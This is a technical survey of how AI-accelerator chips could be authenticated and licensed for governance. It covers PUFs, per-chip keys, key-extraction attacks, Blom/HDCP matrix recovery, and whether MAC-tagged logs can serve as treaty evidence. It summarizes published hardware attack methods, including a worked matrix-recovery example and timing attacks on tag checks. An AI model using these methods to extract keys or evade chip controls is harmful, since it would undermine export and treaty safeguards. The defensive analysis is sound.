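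Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues later tested such attacks on data from real chips in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, and Sayadi and colleagues tried theirs on a programmable chip, so simulation isn't the main weakness in this evidence. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* reports that neural networks need about a tenth as many challenge-response pairs as earlier methods, in both simulation and silicon.

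Some strong PUFs can be broken without machine learning. *Cryptanalysis of Strong Physically Unclonable Functions* (Kraleva, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2022) examined three recent designs that chain random functions together to resist machine-learning attacks. One of them took a 128-bit challenge, but its first layer compressed this to 64 bits. With about 3,600 well-chosen queries, an attacker had a 73% chance of working out which challenges produced the same result after that layer. Each answer the attacker then saw also gave the answer to about 2⁶⁴ other challenges.

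### Claims of resistance in 2026

*Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) tested a new design against five learning methods. All five memorized the pairs they trained on but couldn't predict new ones, and the paper calls the PUF effectively impossible to learn with conventional methods. Five failed attacks are weak evidence for that claim, because a new design may survive for a while only because nobody has written an attack suited to it. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists designs that passed the tests of their day and were broken soon afterwards, including one that researchers proposed in 2020 and broke in 2024. Good results on randomness tests don't help much either, since several broken PUFs had them.

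Fei and colleagues try to replace such tests with a measurement that doesn't depend on any learning method. They simulate at least a million random PUFs of one design, group those that give the same answers to a set of challenges, and measure how closely each group's members agree on new challenges. If they mostly agree, an attacker who knows the original answers can usually predict the new ones. For a three-stage arbiter PUF, an attacker who knows three answers can predict a fourth with a little over 70% accuracy.

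Even with a million PUFs, the method becomes impractical beyond roughly 40 known answers, because a good design would leave hardly any groups of matching PUFs to measure. Two PUFs with unrelated answers agree on 40 challenges only about once in a trillion times, and a million PUFs form about half a trillion pairs. Real attacks use thousands or millions of answers, so a favorable score doesn't guarantee security against an owner who can query the chip freely. A full proof of security is also unlikely. Wisiol and colleagues suggest that proving that no fast algorithm can learn such a PUF would also prove P ≠ NP, one of the hardest problems in computer science.

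Designers can block these attacks by hashing the answers before they leave the chip, which makes a "controlled" PUF. The attacker then has to probe inside the chip to see the raw answers. But one wrong bit changes the whole hash, so the chip must first correct the noise. It then has nearly all the parts of a weak PUF with a MAC, a design that needs no database of pairs and relies on much better-tested cryptography. For an AI accelerator, which has plenty of room for a hash circuit, there seems to be little reason to choose a strong PUF.

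### Physical cloning

Weak PUFs with a single input give learning algorithms no data to learn from, but an attacker can still extract their secrets by physically measuring the chip. In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues read the startup pattern of one microcontroller's SRAM and altered a second microcontroller with a focused ion beam so that its startup pattern was identical. In 2014 Shahin Tajik and colleagues measured the delays inside an arbiter PUF, with a resolution of 6 picoseconds, from the faint light its transistors emit when they switch. They didn't need to know any challenges or answers, and combining several arbiters by XOR didn't prevent the attack, because they could measure each one separately.

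"Unclonable" therefore means that nobody can make a copy by ordinary manufacturing. Both attacks required expensive equipment and access to the silicon, and both targets were simple, older chips. The transistors in a current AI accelerator are far smaller, which makes such measurements harder, but nobody has published a test showing how much harder. The attacker also has to repeat the work for every chip, as they would if each chip had its own key stored in fuses.

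The manufacturer may be able to cheat more easily. Ferens and colleagues describe work in which researchers changed the startup pattern of an SRAM PUF by deliberately aging its cells. A malicious manufacturer could use this to plant a secret it already knew, although the same researchers proposed a countermeasure. One of the main attractions of a PUF is that nobody chooses its secret, and this attack undermines that for rival governments that don't trust each other's chipmakers.

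### PUFs with nothing to hide

In 2009 two research groups proposed removing the verifier's secret. Nathan Beckmann and Miodrag Potkonjak called their version a public PUF, and Ulrich Rührmair called his a SIMPL system, for "simulation possible, but laborious". The manufacturer publishes a complete description of each chip's PUF. Anyone can use the description to compute the right answer to a challenge, but only slowly, while the chip answers almost at once. The verifier accepts an answer only if it is correct and arrives too quickly to have come from a simulation.

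This would give chip governance something very similar to a digital signature, but without relying on number theory. The verifier would hold no secret that it could leak or use to fake a chip's responses, and rival governments could check chips against the same public description.

The difference in speed is hard to measure over the internet. Suppose the chip answers in a microsecond and the best simulation takes a millisecond. Internet delays vary by more than that, so a distant verifier couldn't tell the two apart. It could instead require a chain of a million challenges, each depending on the previous answer, which would take the chip one second and the simulation about 17 minutes. The verifier wouldn't have to repeat the whole chain. A cheater could simulate only about a thousand of the steps in time, so checking a few at random would reveal faked answers.

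The chip must remain much faster than any simulator that someone could build during its working life. A cryptographer can make a key search vastly harder by adding a few bytes to the key, but a PUF's speed advantage over its simulator is much smaller, and a well-funded attacker could narrow it by designing a specialized chip. Researchers have built experimental circuits of this kind, but none appears to have reached a commercial product or a detailed proposal for AI chips.

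### Tags for missiles

Arms-control researchers had also avoided the need to keep a secret, by having the inspector examine the object in person. Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons, developed the reflective particle tag to identify treaty-limited items such as missiles. An inspector coats a small patch of the item with clear resin containing shiny mineral flakes, which settle at random angles. A device lights the patch from several directions in turn and records the reflections. At the next visit, the inspector repeats the measurement and compares the images. Peeling the tag off to move it to another missile would disturb the flakes.

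The tag works like a PUF, but its images don't have to be secret. Both sides can keep copies, because a cheater who has the images still has to place thousands of flakes at exactly the right angles. A distant chip sends only bits, which anyone who knows them can also send. In 2002, a team at MIT described the first silicon PUFs, which made remote checking possible but required the verifier to keep the correct bits secret.

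The tags never became standard for missiles. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, instead relied on production numbers that each country marked on its own mobile missiles. For AI chips, a tag across the joint between a GPU and its circuit board could help an inspector confirm that nobody had swapped the GPU since the last visit, but a regulator could not learn anything from it between visits.

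### PUFs in today's chips

Bellemare notes that weak PUFs are already widely used in commercial products, especially small connected devices, but nobody has yet shown a strong PUF to be secure. NXP has put SRAM PUFs in microcontrollers, and Intel in its Stratix 10 programmable chips. Synopsys, which bought the specialist company Intrinsic ID in 2024, licenses the technology to other chipmakers.

AMD's Versal AI Core chips, which combine programmable logic with an array of small AI processors, contain a PUF that can encrypt a stored key, but companies don't train the largest models on these chips. No leading data-center GPU appears to have a publicly documented PUF, and Nvidia's public descriptions of the H100 refer to an identity key in fuses. A regulator that wanted PUFs in such GPUs would probably have to wait for a new chip design, although a GPU's existing SRAM could in theory work as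 a PUF if the firmware could read the cells before anything else wrote to them.

Governance proposals give PUFs a modest role. Petrie suggests that a PUF could supply the pre-shared bits in an off-switch. This would need error correction, because at 5% noise all 50 bits of a license would match only 8% of the time. A more ambitious use would be to protect the hardware around the chip. Petrie and Aarne propose a secure enclosure around the accelerator and the processor that monitors it, so that an owner can't tamper with either unnoticed. Conventional enclosures use battery power to detect intrusion and erase the keys, but the device also loses its keys if the battery dies in a warehouse.

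An enclosure that is itself a PUF can protect a device against tampering without a battery. Ferens and colleagues describe a cage that surrounds a circuit and derives its output from electrical capacitance. In 2019 Vincent Immler and colleagues reported tests on 115 flexible covers, each containing a fine mesh of electrodes. When the device starts, it checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits, measures the capacitances between the electrodes, and derives a key from them. Drilling through the cover changes the capacitances or breaks the mesh, so the device can no longer recover the key that unlocks its data.

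A cover like this would help a regulator distinguish GPUs that stopped responding while in storage from those whose owners had cut through the cover, because only the stored GPUs would recover their keys and respond again. But an H100 can give off 700 watts of heat, and its enclosure would need openings for cooling, power and high-speed data. Heat and rough handling also shift capacitances, so the system would have to tolerate enough change to keep honest owners' GPUs working, but not so much that a careful attacker might get through. Nobody appears to have published tests of such a cover on a data-center accelerator.

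## What an attacker gains by extracting one chip's key

If every chip has an independent key, an owner who extracts one chip's secret, by reading its fuses or measuring its PUF, compromises only that chip. A common objection to shared keys is that extraction breaks the whole scheme. This has happened to several well-known products, but only because their designers gave many devices the same key, stored a master key in each device, or computed the keys from a secret that a few devices could reveal together.

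| How the designer arranges the keys | Attestation: chips the attacker can impersonate | Licensing: chips the attacker can license |
|---|---|---|
| One key for all chips | All | All |
| Separate keys, but devices also store the master key | All | All |
| Keys computed from a hidden matrix | One, or all after enough extractions | One, or all after enough extractions |
| Independent keys | One | One |
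| Public-key signatures, for comparison | One | None |

Keys derived from a master key count as independent here if the master key never leaves the verifier's HSM. The table leaves out theft from the verifier, which can expose every chip without anyone opening a chip.

If each chip has its own independent key, the risk of key extraction is no reason to prefer signatures for attestation, because a stolen signing key does the same damage as a stolen shared secret. The risk does give some reason to prefer signatures for licensing, because the chip can check them without storing a secret.

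### One key for all devices

Philips Hue smart lamps accept firmware updates by radio, and all lamps of the same type used the same AES key to decrypt and authenticate them. In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2016), Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues reported recovering this key from power measurements within a few days, using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. They didn't have to break into the chip's protected memory or see a genuine update for that chip. They could then write firmware that any lamp of that type would accept, and an infected lamp could pass it on to its neighbors.

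Anyone who extracted a global key from an AI chip could use it to evade licensing on smuggled chips and to forge messages to other people's chips. If the key authenticated firmware, as it did in the lamps, an attacker could disable GPUs on the other side of the world.

A global key is also hard to keep secret when many companies need it. The Hue lamps contained a second global key, which the ZigBee Alliance gave to every member developing products for its lighting standard. Ronen and colleagues note that this key leaked in 2015 and that anyone can find it online.

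A global key can undermine public-key signatures too, as it did in AMD's Zen processors. These processors check an RSA signature before they load new microcode, the low-level code that controls how they carry out instructions. AMD computed the hash inside that signature with CMAC, which needs a key, so every processor had to hold the same one. Researchers at Google found that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example key from a NIST publication, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. Solar Designer (2025) quotes their explanation at length in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

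CMAC was not designed to stop someone who has the key from finding two messages with the same tag. That person can calculate every intermediate value and choose a block that gives an altered message the original tag. The Google team produced RSA public keys with the same hash as AMD's own, and microcode that matched a genuine signature. A properly secret key would only have delayed the attack, since reading it from one processor would have exposed all the others.

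AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists Zen 1 through Zen 5 as affected and says a complete fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer. The designer of an AI chip might want to reuse an AES circuit in the same way, to save the area of a separate hash circuit. CMAC would be fine for authenticating a license with that chip's own key, but not for hashing firmware before a signature check.

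### A master key inside the device

Giving each device its own key offers less protection if other devices store the key it was derived from. In KeeLoq, a system for car and garage remotes, each remote's key is derived from a manufacturer key, which the receiver also stores so that it can work out the key of any new remote. In 2008, Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues showed in *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* that power measurements could reveal both kinds of key. They could clone a remote using its own key, and with the manufacturer key they could clone other remotes from a distance after eavesdropping on at most two messages.

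The same weakness could appear in chip governance if the verifier were in the owner's building. A regulator might install a small device in each data center to check GPUs or renew licenses without an internet connection. If the device could compute any GPU's key from that GPU's serial number, the owner could get every key in the series by breaking into one device. Loading each device with only the keys of the GPUs in its building would be safer.

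### Keys computed from a hidden matrix

Sometimes two devices have to authenticate each other without a server. For instance, GPUs in a cluster might refuse to exchange data with unapproved chips. If every pair had its own key, each of 100,000 chips would have to store 99,999 keys. In the early 1980s, the cryptographer Rolf Blom found a way for each device to store far fewer secrets.

In Blom's scheme, an authority chooses a secret symmetric matrix *D* with *k* rows and *k* columns. Device *i* gets a public identifier *v*ᵢ, which is a list of *k* numbers, and a private key vector *Dv*ᵢ. When two devices meet, they exchange identifiers, and each multiplies the other's identifier by its own key vector. Because *D* is symmetric, they get the same result and can use it as their shared key:

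*v*ⱼ · *Dv*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ · *Dv*ⱼ

For a small example, let the rows of *D* be (3, 5) and (5, 2), and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11:

| Device | Public identifier | Private key vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (2, 9) |
| B | (1, 4) | (1, 2) |

Device A computes 1 × 2 + 4 × 9 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 5. Device B computes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

An attacker who opens only A can impersonate A but learns nothing about the key that B shares with some third device, because for each of the 11 possible values of that key, some matrix *D* is consistent with what A holds. An attacker who also opens B can recover *D* and compute every key in the scheme. Subtracting A's identifier from B's gives (0, 2), and subtracting their key vectors gives (10, 4). Halving (10, 4) gives (5, 2), the second column of *D*. Subtracting twice that column from A's key vector gives the first column, (3,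 5).

With a larger matrix, the same method works once the attacker has key vectors from *k* devices whose identifiers are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. The attacker can then compute the key of every device, including those the manufacturer hasn't made yet.

HDCP, which protects video sent from a player to a screen, used a close relative of Blom's scheme with *k* = 40. Each identifier contained 20 ones and 20 zeros, so a device computed a shared key by adding up 20 of its 40 secret numbers. The designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 gates and avoided standard public-key methods. In 2001 Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that a desktop computer could recover the matrix in seconds from the keys of 40 suitable devices. Forty randomly chosen devices had about a 30% chance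 of being suitable, and 50 had a 99.9% chance of including a suitable 40. An attacker might not have to open any devices, because a manufacturer could buy 10,000 keys for $16,000.

HDCP had a blacklist for stolen keys, but someone with the matrix could make up identities that weren't on it. A chip regulator could reject any identity it hadn't issued, but an attacker could still copy the issued ones, because the matrix also gives their keys. Crosby and colleagues found the same problem with having the authority sign each identifier, which would prevent new identities but not copies of existing ones.

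The matrix appeared on the internet in September 2010. Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine on September 16, two days after the first reports, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Despite the word "theft" in that headline, segher and Wanda described in *The master key*, a December 2024 talk, how they had derived the matrix using public sources and fairly cheap hardware.

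A chip designer could choose a larger matrix. With *k* = 10,000 and 256-bit numbers, an attacker would have to open 10,000 chips, but each chip would have to store 320 kilobytes of secrets. A government with 100,000 GPUs might still think it worth opening a tenth of them to forge the keys of the rest.

### How hard it is to read a key

Some of the best recent evidence comes from the RP2350, a microcontroller made by Raspberry Pi. The company invited researchers to recover a 128-bit secret from the chip's antifuses and eventually paid four winners $20,000 each. *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks that used voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses or lasers to make the chip malfunction, and one that read the antifuses directly.

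Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, read antifuses by imaging many cells at once with a focused ion beam. Their method takes one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on the machine. The machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university may rent one out for about $200 an hour, so machine time for one key might come to around a thousand dollars. Antifuses had a reputation for being almost impossible to read, and the researchers estimate that cutting through the cells and imaging them one by one would cost more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. Working out the memory's layout took two practice chips and about three days, and an attacker has to do that only once for each chip model.

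Zonenberg and colleagues' method reads the cells in pairs and shows only whether at least one of the two is programmed. This still reveals the whole key if the neighboring cells are blank, which they think is likely in many real products.

Preparing the chip for extraction destroys it, because the attacker has to polish away the wiring above the cells. If all GPUs had the same key, an attacker could destroy one and unlock the rest. With a matrix like HDCP's, they might have to destroy 50. With independent keys, the extracted key could license only the GPU that was destroyed to get it. The attacker could still use that key to give another GPU a false identity in attestation, but they would have to destroy one GPU for each false identity.

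Other attacks leave the chip running. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, used a laser to recover a 128-bit test secret from a newer version of the RP2350 that Raspberry Pi had hardened against fault attacks. The equipment cost about $250,000, and the attacker has to expose the back of the silicon. Plin calibrated the laser on the target chip itself, so the result doesn't show how quickly an attacker could extract the secret from a second chip.

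Lasers can also be much cheaper. One winner of the first challenge built a laser system from scratch, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of such systems at less than €1,000. Some attacks need no laser. In *Hello Again* (2026), brief disturbances to the supply voltage made Winbond flash chips reveal the HMAC key that protects their counters against replay.

Not every attempt succeeds quickly. Raspberry Pi launched a second challenge in July 2025, and the organizers told a participant in September 2026 that they still had no winning entry, according to *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026). The paper presents its own key-extraction results without the organizers' endorsement.

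The RP2350 has much larger features than a current AI accelerator. Petrie's paper on off-switches argues that the features of advanced chips are too small for most common ion-beam tools to resolve, but that argument is about editing circuits rather than reading memory cells. Zonenberg and colleagues expect the physics behind their method to apply to antifuses from many manufacturers and technology generations. The cost of extracting a key from a current GPU therefore remains uncertain, and it would be unwise to assume that smaller transistors make extraction impossible.

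An owner with a laboratory can also attack the license check instead of extracting the key. Some of the RP2350 attacks got past signature verification, and *Keyless Entry* (2025) describes a fault attack on the HMAC check in storage chips. Signatures therefore have a smaller advantage in licensing than the table suggests. They still help because an attacker may need to repeat a fault every time the chip restarts, while an attacker with a stolen key can make licenses indefinitely.

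### Defenses against an owner with many chips

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips on a budget of $1 billion, or $100,000 per chip. If a laser system like Plin's could extract one GPU's key per day, 28 such systems could extract 10,000 keys in a year, and the equipment would cost $7 million. Nobody knows whether the method would work on a GPU, let alone at that speed. But the calculation shows that although independent keys stop one extraction from compromising other chips, they don't ensure that extracting 10,000 keys is unaffordable.

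If each chip contains 10,000 independently keyed blocks, the same budget allows only $10 per key, or about three minutes on a rented ion beam. Zonenberg and colleagues read 2,048 pairs of cells in about an hour. At that rate, reading 10,000 256-bit keys would take 52 days and cost $250,000, and the chip would be useless afterwards.

This works only if the keys are also independent of one another within the chip. If the blocks derived their keys from one secret stored on the chip, an attacker would need only that secret. In attestation, the verifier would also have to require a contribution from every block, or at least from a random selection of blocks, because otherwise an attacker could fake the answer with one key.

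Designers can make the memory harder to read. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest programming the opposite value into the other cell of each pair, so that their basic method reads every bit as a 1, but they expect that better imaging could defeat this countermeasure. A PUF has no programmed cells to find, but researchers have cloned PUFs too.

Another defense is to change the key after every check. The chip and the verifier could both compute a new key from the old one and the latest nonce, then erase the old one:

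*K*ₙ₊₁ = HMAC(*K*ₙ, nonce)

Suppose a thief extracts *K*₅₀ and copies it to another computer, which answers the next check. The verifier and the copy move on to *K*₅₁ while the real chip still has *K*₅₀, so the real chip will fail if it answers again. A smuggler can avoid this by never letting the real chip answer again. In licensing, changing the key after each check achieves even less, because the owner can see every message and update the stolen key whenever the chip updates its own. Key changes may also cause trouble for honest owners, since one lost message can leave the chip and the verifier with different keys.

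Verifiers can also look for duplicate identities. If responses under one serial number come from both Singapore and Frankfurt within a minute, or report more computation than one GPU can perform, someone has probably copied the chip's key. These checks prevent an attacker from hiding hundreds of unregistered GPUs behind one stolen identity, but they don't catch an attacker who answers with a single copy of the key while the real GPU runs elsewhere without responding.

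A state that owns the chips can exploit that gap on a large scale. It can practice on as many chips as it likes, and it doesn't have to hide the laboratory from its own police. It can also move the GPUs to a secret site and leave cheap computers at the declared site to answer authentication challenges in their place. An inspector could choose serial numbers at random and ask to see the corresponding GPUs, which might reveal the switch when more cryptography would not. If the state had moved 1,000 of its 100,000 GPUs, a check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

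## Why a shared-key record does not convince a third party

A state that catches a rival breaking an agreement on AI chips may want allies, a court or the United Nations to act on what it found. Its records will help only if the rival can't plausibly disown them. Cryptographers call this property non-repudiation. An international standard (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines its main form as protection against a sender falsely denying that they created and sent a message.

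A MAC doesn't prove to a third party that the chip sent a message, because a verifier that can check a tag could also make one for a message the chip never sent. A valid tag shows only that someone with the key made it. The verifier knows that it didn't make the tag itself, so it can conclude that the chip did, but nobody else can rule out that the verifier made it.

### An accusation between two states

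Suppose State A and State B agree that the GPUs in B's registered data centers may train models for at most 12 hours a day. Every night, each GPU sends A its serial number, the date and its hours of training, with an authentication tag computed with a key it shares with A. A later publishes 30 nights of logs that record 1,000 of the GPUs training for 21 hours a day, and B replies that A wrote the logs itself.

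State C, which is neutral, asks A for the keys and recomputes all 30,000 tags. They all match, but they would also match if A had invented the logs, and an ordinary laptop could produce such a forgery in under a second. Now that C has the keys, it could forge logs too, so the GPUs need new keys before anyone can rely on their reports again. If the GPUs had signed their logs with private keys that A never held, C could have checked the signatures with public keys, and B would have had to claim that someone stole the private keys to dispute the logs.

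The argument that this disqualifies MACs has four premises:

1. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one.
2. A can check the tags, so A could have forged the logs.
3. Outsiders should give no weight to logs that the accuser could have forged.
4. Treaty verification needs logs that carry weight with outsiders.

Anyone who can check a tag with a MAC algorithm can also forge one, but this is not true of every device that uses a MAC. An engineer can build a module that checks tags but cannot be used to generate them, or can give each verifier different secrets. Both approaches have drawbacks, discussed below.

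Outsiders should give the logs some weight, depending on how likely they think A is to forge them. Suppose C initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B broke the limit, in which case A would certainly have the logs. If C thinks there is a 20% chance that A would forge such logs if B were innocent, seeing them should raise C's estimate to 83%. If C puts that chance at 80%, the estimate should rise only to 56%. The logs are about as strong as evidence as A's word, and C can combine them with other evidence, such as the data center's electricity use.

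B's own copies of the messages could also help. If B is innocent, it can show C the tagged reports of 12 hours or less that its GPUs sent to A, which a guilty B would not have unless it had extracted the keys. A would have to give C a hash of each key at the start, because otherwise A could forge logs under new keys and claim that those were the real ones. This would work well against a company without a laboratory to extract the keys, but a state might be able to extract them and forge innocent logs. C would then have two valid sets of logs and could not tell which side had forged one.

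### Who has to be convinced

Whether treaty evidence must convince outsiders depends on how a state plans to use it. Gustavus Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1987) gives the example of the United States resuming atmospheric nuclear tests in 1962 after the Soviet Union broke a moratorium. The United States had to convince only itself. Its formal findings on other countries' treaty compliance work similarly. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a State Department bureau weighs the available intelligence against the treaty's obligations and often adds a caveat such as "likely violation".

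For export control, a tagged location report would be enough for a regulator to send an inspector or refuse to renew a license. Prosecuting a smuggler or persuading allies to join sanctions requires stronger evidence. The regulator could use the tagged report as a lead and base its public case on what the inspector found.

An owner might also produce a license with a valid tag that the authority denies issuing. A court can't tell from the tag whether the authority is lying or the owner extracted the chip's key and forged the license.

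One advantage of lacking non-repudiation is that leaks do less damage. Usage logs could reveal how many GPUs a company or army has and when it trains its models. If an inspector leaked signed logs, anyone with the public keys could confirm they were genuine. When WikiLeaks published the emails of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, in 2016, outsiders confirmed that many of the emails were real by checking signatures that mail servers had added automatically. If the logs were authenticated with MACs instead, the owner could say that the inspector's agency had invented them.

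For nuclear test-ban inspections, Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* proposes designated-verifier signatures, which only chosen parties can check. One aim is to reduce the risk that someone blackmails the signer. But deniability is only a partial defense, because a newspaper may believe a leak without cryptographic proof.

### Simmons and the test-ban sensors

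Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia, which was designing seismic stations to verify a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The United States would put sensors in boreholes on Soviet territory to transmit seismic readings. As the monitoring state, it had to know that the readings were genuine. The Soviet Union, as the host, had to be able to read them to check that the sensors weren't sending information the treaty didn't allow. Ideally, neither side would be able to forge the readings.

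Encrypting everything under a key known only to the United States would have prevented Soviet forgeries, but the Soviets would have been unable to read the data. In 1972 Simmons and his colleagues Stewart and Stokes found a compromise that cryptographers would now call a message authentication code (MAC). The station sent its readings unencrypted, followed by a much shorter tag that depended on every part of them. The host could read the data immediately, but at first had to trust that the tag contained no hidden message.

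The United States would later give the host the key so that the host could recompute the tag. To hide a chosen message in the tag, the United States would have had to find a key that turned the readings into that message. The host would have to solve the same problem to forge a reading, so both sides relied on the strength of the same cipher. Changing the key for every block of data could shorten the host's wait for the key to about the round-trip time of a satellite link.

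The compromise still couldn't settle a dispute. The United States had the key from the beginning, so the Soviets could have dismissed an incriminating reading as American disinformation. After the key's release, the Soviets could have forged readings too.

Public-key cryptography, which appeared in the open literature in 1976, let the Soviets, as hosts, check the sensor's messages without waiting. Any third party could also check them with the public key. The sensor could hold the private key and erase it if anyone tampered with the device. But Simmons saw that this alone wouldn't settle disputes either, because the United States had installed the private key and could have kept a copy.

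Simmons proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and an arbiter each build a separate signing device. The data would pass through all three in turn, and everyone would have all three public keys. Nobody could forge a reading without all the private keys. The Soviets couldn't disown a reading by publishing their own private key, because the other two would still be secret. Simmons had also considered combining three secrets into a single key, but that would have required each side to trust equipment it hadn't built. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), after nearly two decades of work, he called the three-device design a complete technical solution.

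The same problem could arise with AI chips that use signatures. If an American manufacturer loads a private key into each GPU, a rival state can dispute a signed log just as State B disputed a tagged one. It would be better for the chip to generate its own private key and export only the public one, but the rival would still have to believe that the chip does this. The owner could also extract a GPU's private key and publish it, after which nobody could be sure who had signed that GPU's logs.

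Signed evidence can also become less convincing later. If someone learns to forge elliptic-curve signatures in 2035, a log from 2027 that a regulator kept as evidence will be open to doubt. The regulator would need other proof that the signed log existed before 2035, such as a hash of it that a neutral body stored in 2027.

Later work on test-ban monitoring continued to rely on public keys. A 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended them for monitoring by many countries, and *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (Craft) proposed a way to manage them. For monitoring warheads, *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device that uses both secret and public keys. The device checks that the data came from genuine sensors and signs it. The host can then review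 and redact the data before passing it on, without the monitoring state losing confidence in what remains.

Mukhortova and Afonin also recommend a mixture, with HMAC for large volumes of routine data and signatures for critical evidence. But a routine GPU log may become critical evidence months later. A chip could solve this by combining each day's logs into a Merkle tree and signing only the root. The signature could be hash-based, which would keep non-repudiation without relying on number theory.

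### Bank cards

Banks have faced the same argument in court. A customer denies making a withdrawal, the bank presents a computer record, and the customer answers that the bank's staff or faulty systems could have created it. In 1980 a New York court believed one such customer, Dorothy Judd, over Citibank's printouts.

In 1992, a British police officer named John Munden complained about six withdrawals, totaling £460, from his account at the Halifax. A court convicted him of attempted fraud. On appeal, the judge ordered the Halifax to let the defense's experts examine its computer systems. When the Halifax refused, the court excluded its computer evidence, and Munden won his appeal in 1996.

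A modern chip card computes a MAC over the details of each transaction, using a key that it shares with the bank that issued it. This makes the card much harder to copy than one with a magnetic strip, but it doesn't help settle a dispute between the customer and the bank, because the bank can compute the same MAC. Courts may accept the bank's records anyway. In 2009 a British judge sided with the Halifax bank against Alain Job, who had denied making about £2,100 of withdrawals with a chip card.

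Banks have kept using shared keys because laws and contracts settle most of these disputes. US rules, for example, generally require the bank to prove that the customer authorized a disputed electronic transfer. A treaty could likewise specify how a tagged log may be used. The log might entitle State A to an inspection within a week but not count as proof of a violation. State B would then have less reason to argue about who wrote the log, although A could still use forged logs to demand inspections.

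### Repairs and their price

Several methods give a shared-key record some of the force of a signature:

| Method | Who could forge a record | Who can check it in a later dispute | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The third party | Anyone who trusts the third party | Both sides must accept it, and it usually has to be online |
| Verify-only modules | Anyone who extracts the key or kept a copy | Anyone with a module | Both sides must trust the hardware |
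| Delayed keys (TESLA) | Anyone, once the key is public | Only those who received the record in time | Reliable clocks |
| Different secrets for each verifier | A large enough group of verifiers | Only verifiers enrolled in advance | Large keys and records |

**Trusted third parties.** ISO/IEC (2010), in standard 13888-2, describe how to get non-repudiation from symmetric cryptography with the help of a third party. For a GPU's log, it could work like this:

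1. The GPU sends the log to the third party, with a tag under a key that only the two of them share.
2. The third party checks the tag, then computes a second tag over the log, the GPU's identity and the time, using a key that nobody else has. The standard calls the result a secure envelope.
3. State A receives the log and the envelope, and asks the third party whether they match.
4. In a dispute, State C sends the third party the same question.

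A can't forge the envelope because it never has the key. The third party can forge anything, and a thief who stole its key could cast doubt on every past record. The third party also has to remain available and acceptable to both sides for as long as a dispute might arise. The standard, which ISO/IEC confirmed as current in 2021, does not cover arbitration, and ISO/IEC say that non-repudiation makes sense only within a clearly defined security policy and legal environment. Rival governments would still have to agree on who the third party should be.

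A security module can hold the shared key, compare a submitted tag with the correct one, and report only whether they match. IBM's architecture for bank security modules, for instance, includes a type of key that can verify MACs but not generate them. If State A had only such a module, State B could no longer say that A had computed the tags itself.

The module must not reveal the correct tag when it rejects a wrong one, because an attacker could then use it to make forgeries. It must also take the same amount of time for every comparison. If it checked a 16-byte tag one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte, an attacker who measured the delay could find each byte in at most 256 tries, and the whole tag in at most 4,096. Hackers used this method against the Xbox 360 game console in 2007.

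B could still claim that A kept a copy of the key when it loaded the module, or extracted the key in a laboratory. Inspecting the module for signs of tampering might rebut the claim of extraction. Simmons describes a much older version of this idea, in which the US military gave the people at both ends of a link matching sealed packets that contained a secret code for authenticating a message. Anyone who could produce their packet unopened had good evidence that they hadn't known the code and so couldn't have forged the message.

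**Keys released after a delay.** Another method uses time to separate making a tag from checking it. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005), in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)*, describe it for a sender that broadcasts to many receivers who don't trust one another. The sender picks a random last key and works backward with a one-way function *F*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse:

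*K*ᵢ = *F*(*K*ᵢ₊₁)

Receivers start with an authentic copy of the first key, *K*₀. The sender uses one key for each interval and publishes it some intervals later. With one-minute intervals and a three-minute delay, the sender tags messages in minute 5 with a key derived from *K*₅ and publishes *K*₅ in minute 8. A receiver stores the message, waits for *K*₅, applies *F* to check that *K*₅ leads back to an earlier key, and then checks the tag. The receiver must also be sure that the message arrived before minute 8 began, because after that anyone could have made the tag. If its clock might be ten seconds slow, it must reject any message tagged for minute 5 that arrives in the last ten seconds of minute 7 by that clock.

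With TESLA, an authority could broadcast licenses to every GPU. Each GPU would store only *K*₀, which isn't secret, so opening one would reveal nothing useful. But an owner who could slow a GPU's clock could wait until a key was public and then forge a license that the GPU would accept as on time.

Delaying the key's release doesn't help much with old evidence. Perrig and colleagues say that a receiver can know a stream is authentic but can't prove it to a third party. State C could check B's logs for itself if it received them live. But if it first saw them a month later, it would need proof that they existed before the key's release, perhaps from a neutral body that had stored a hash of each log on arrival.

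Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, uses TESLA to help receivers detect false navigation data. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), the receiver checks a public-key signature on the first key, then the chain of keys, and finally the tag. The service is meant for consumers and professionals. The document refers governments that need non-repudiation to a separate restricted service.

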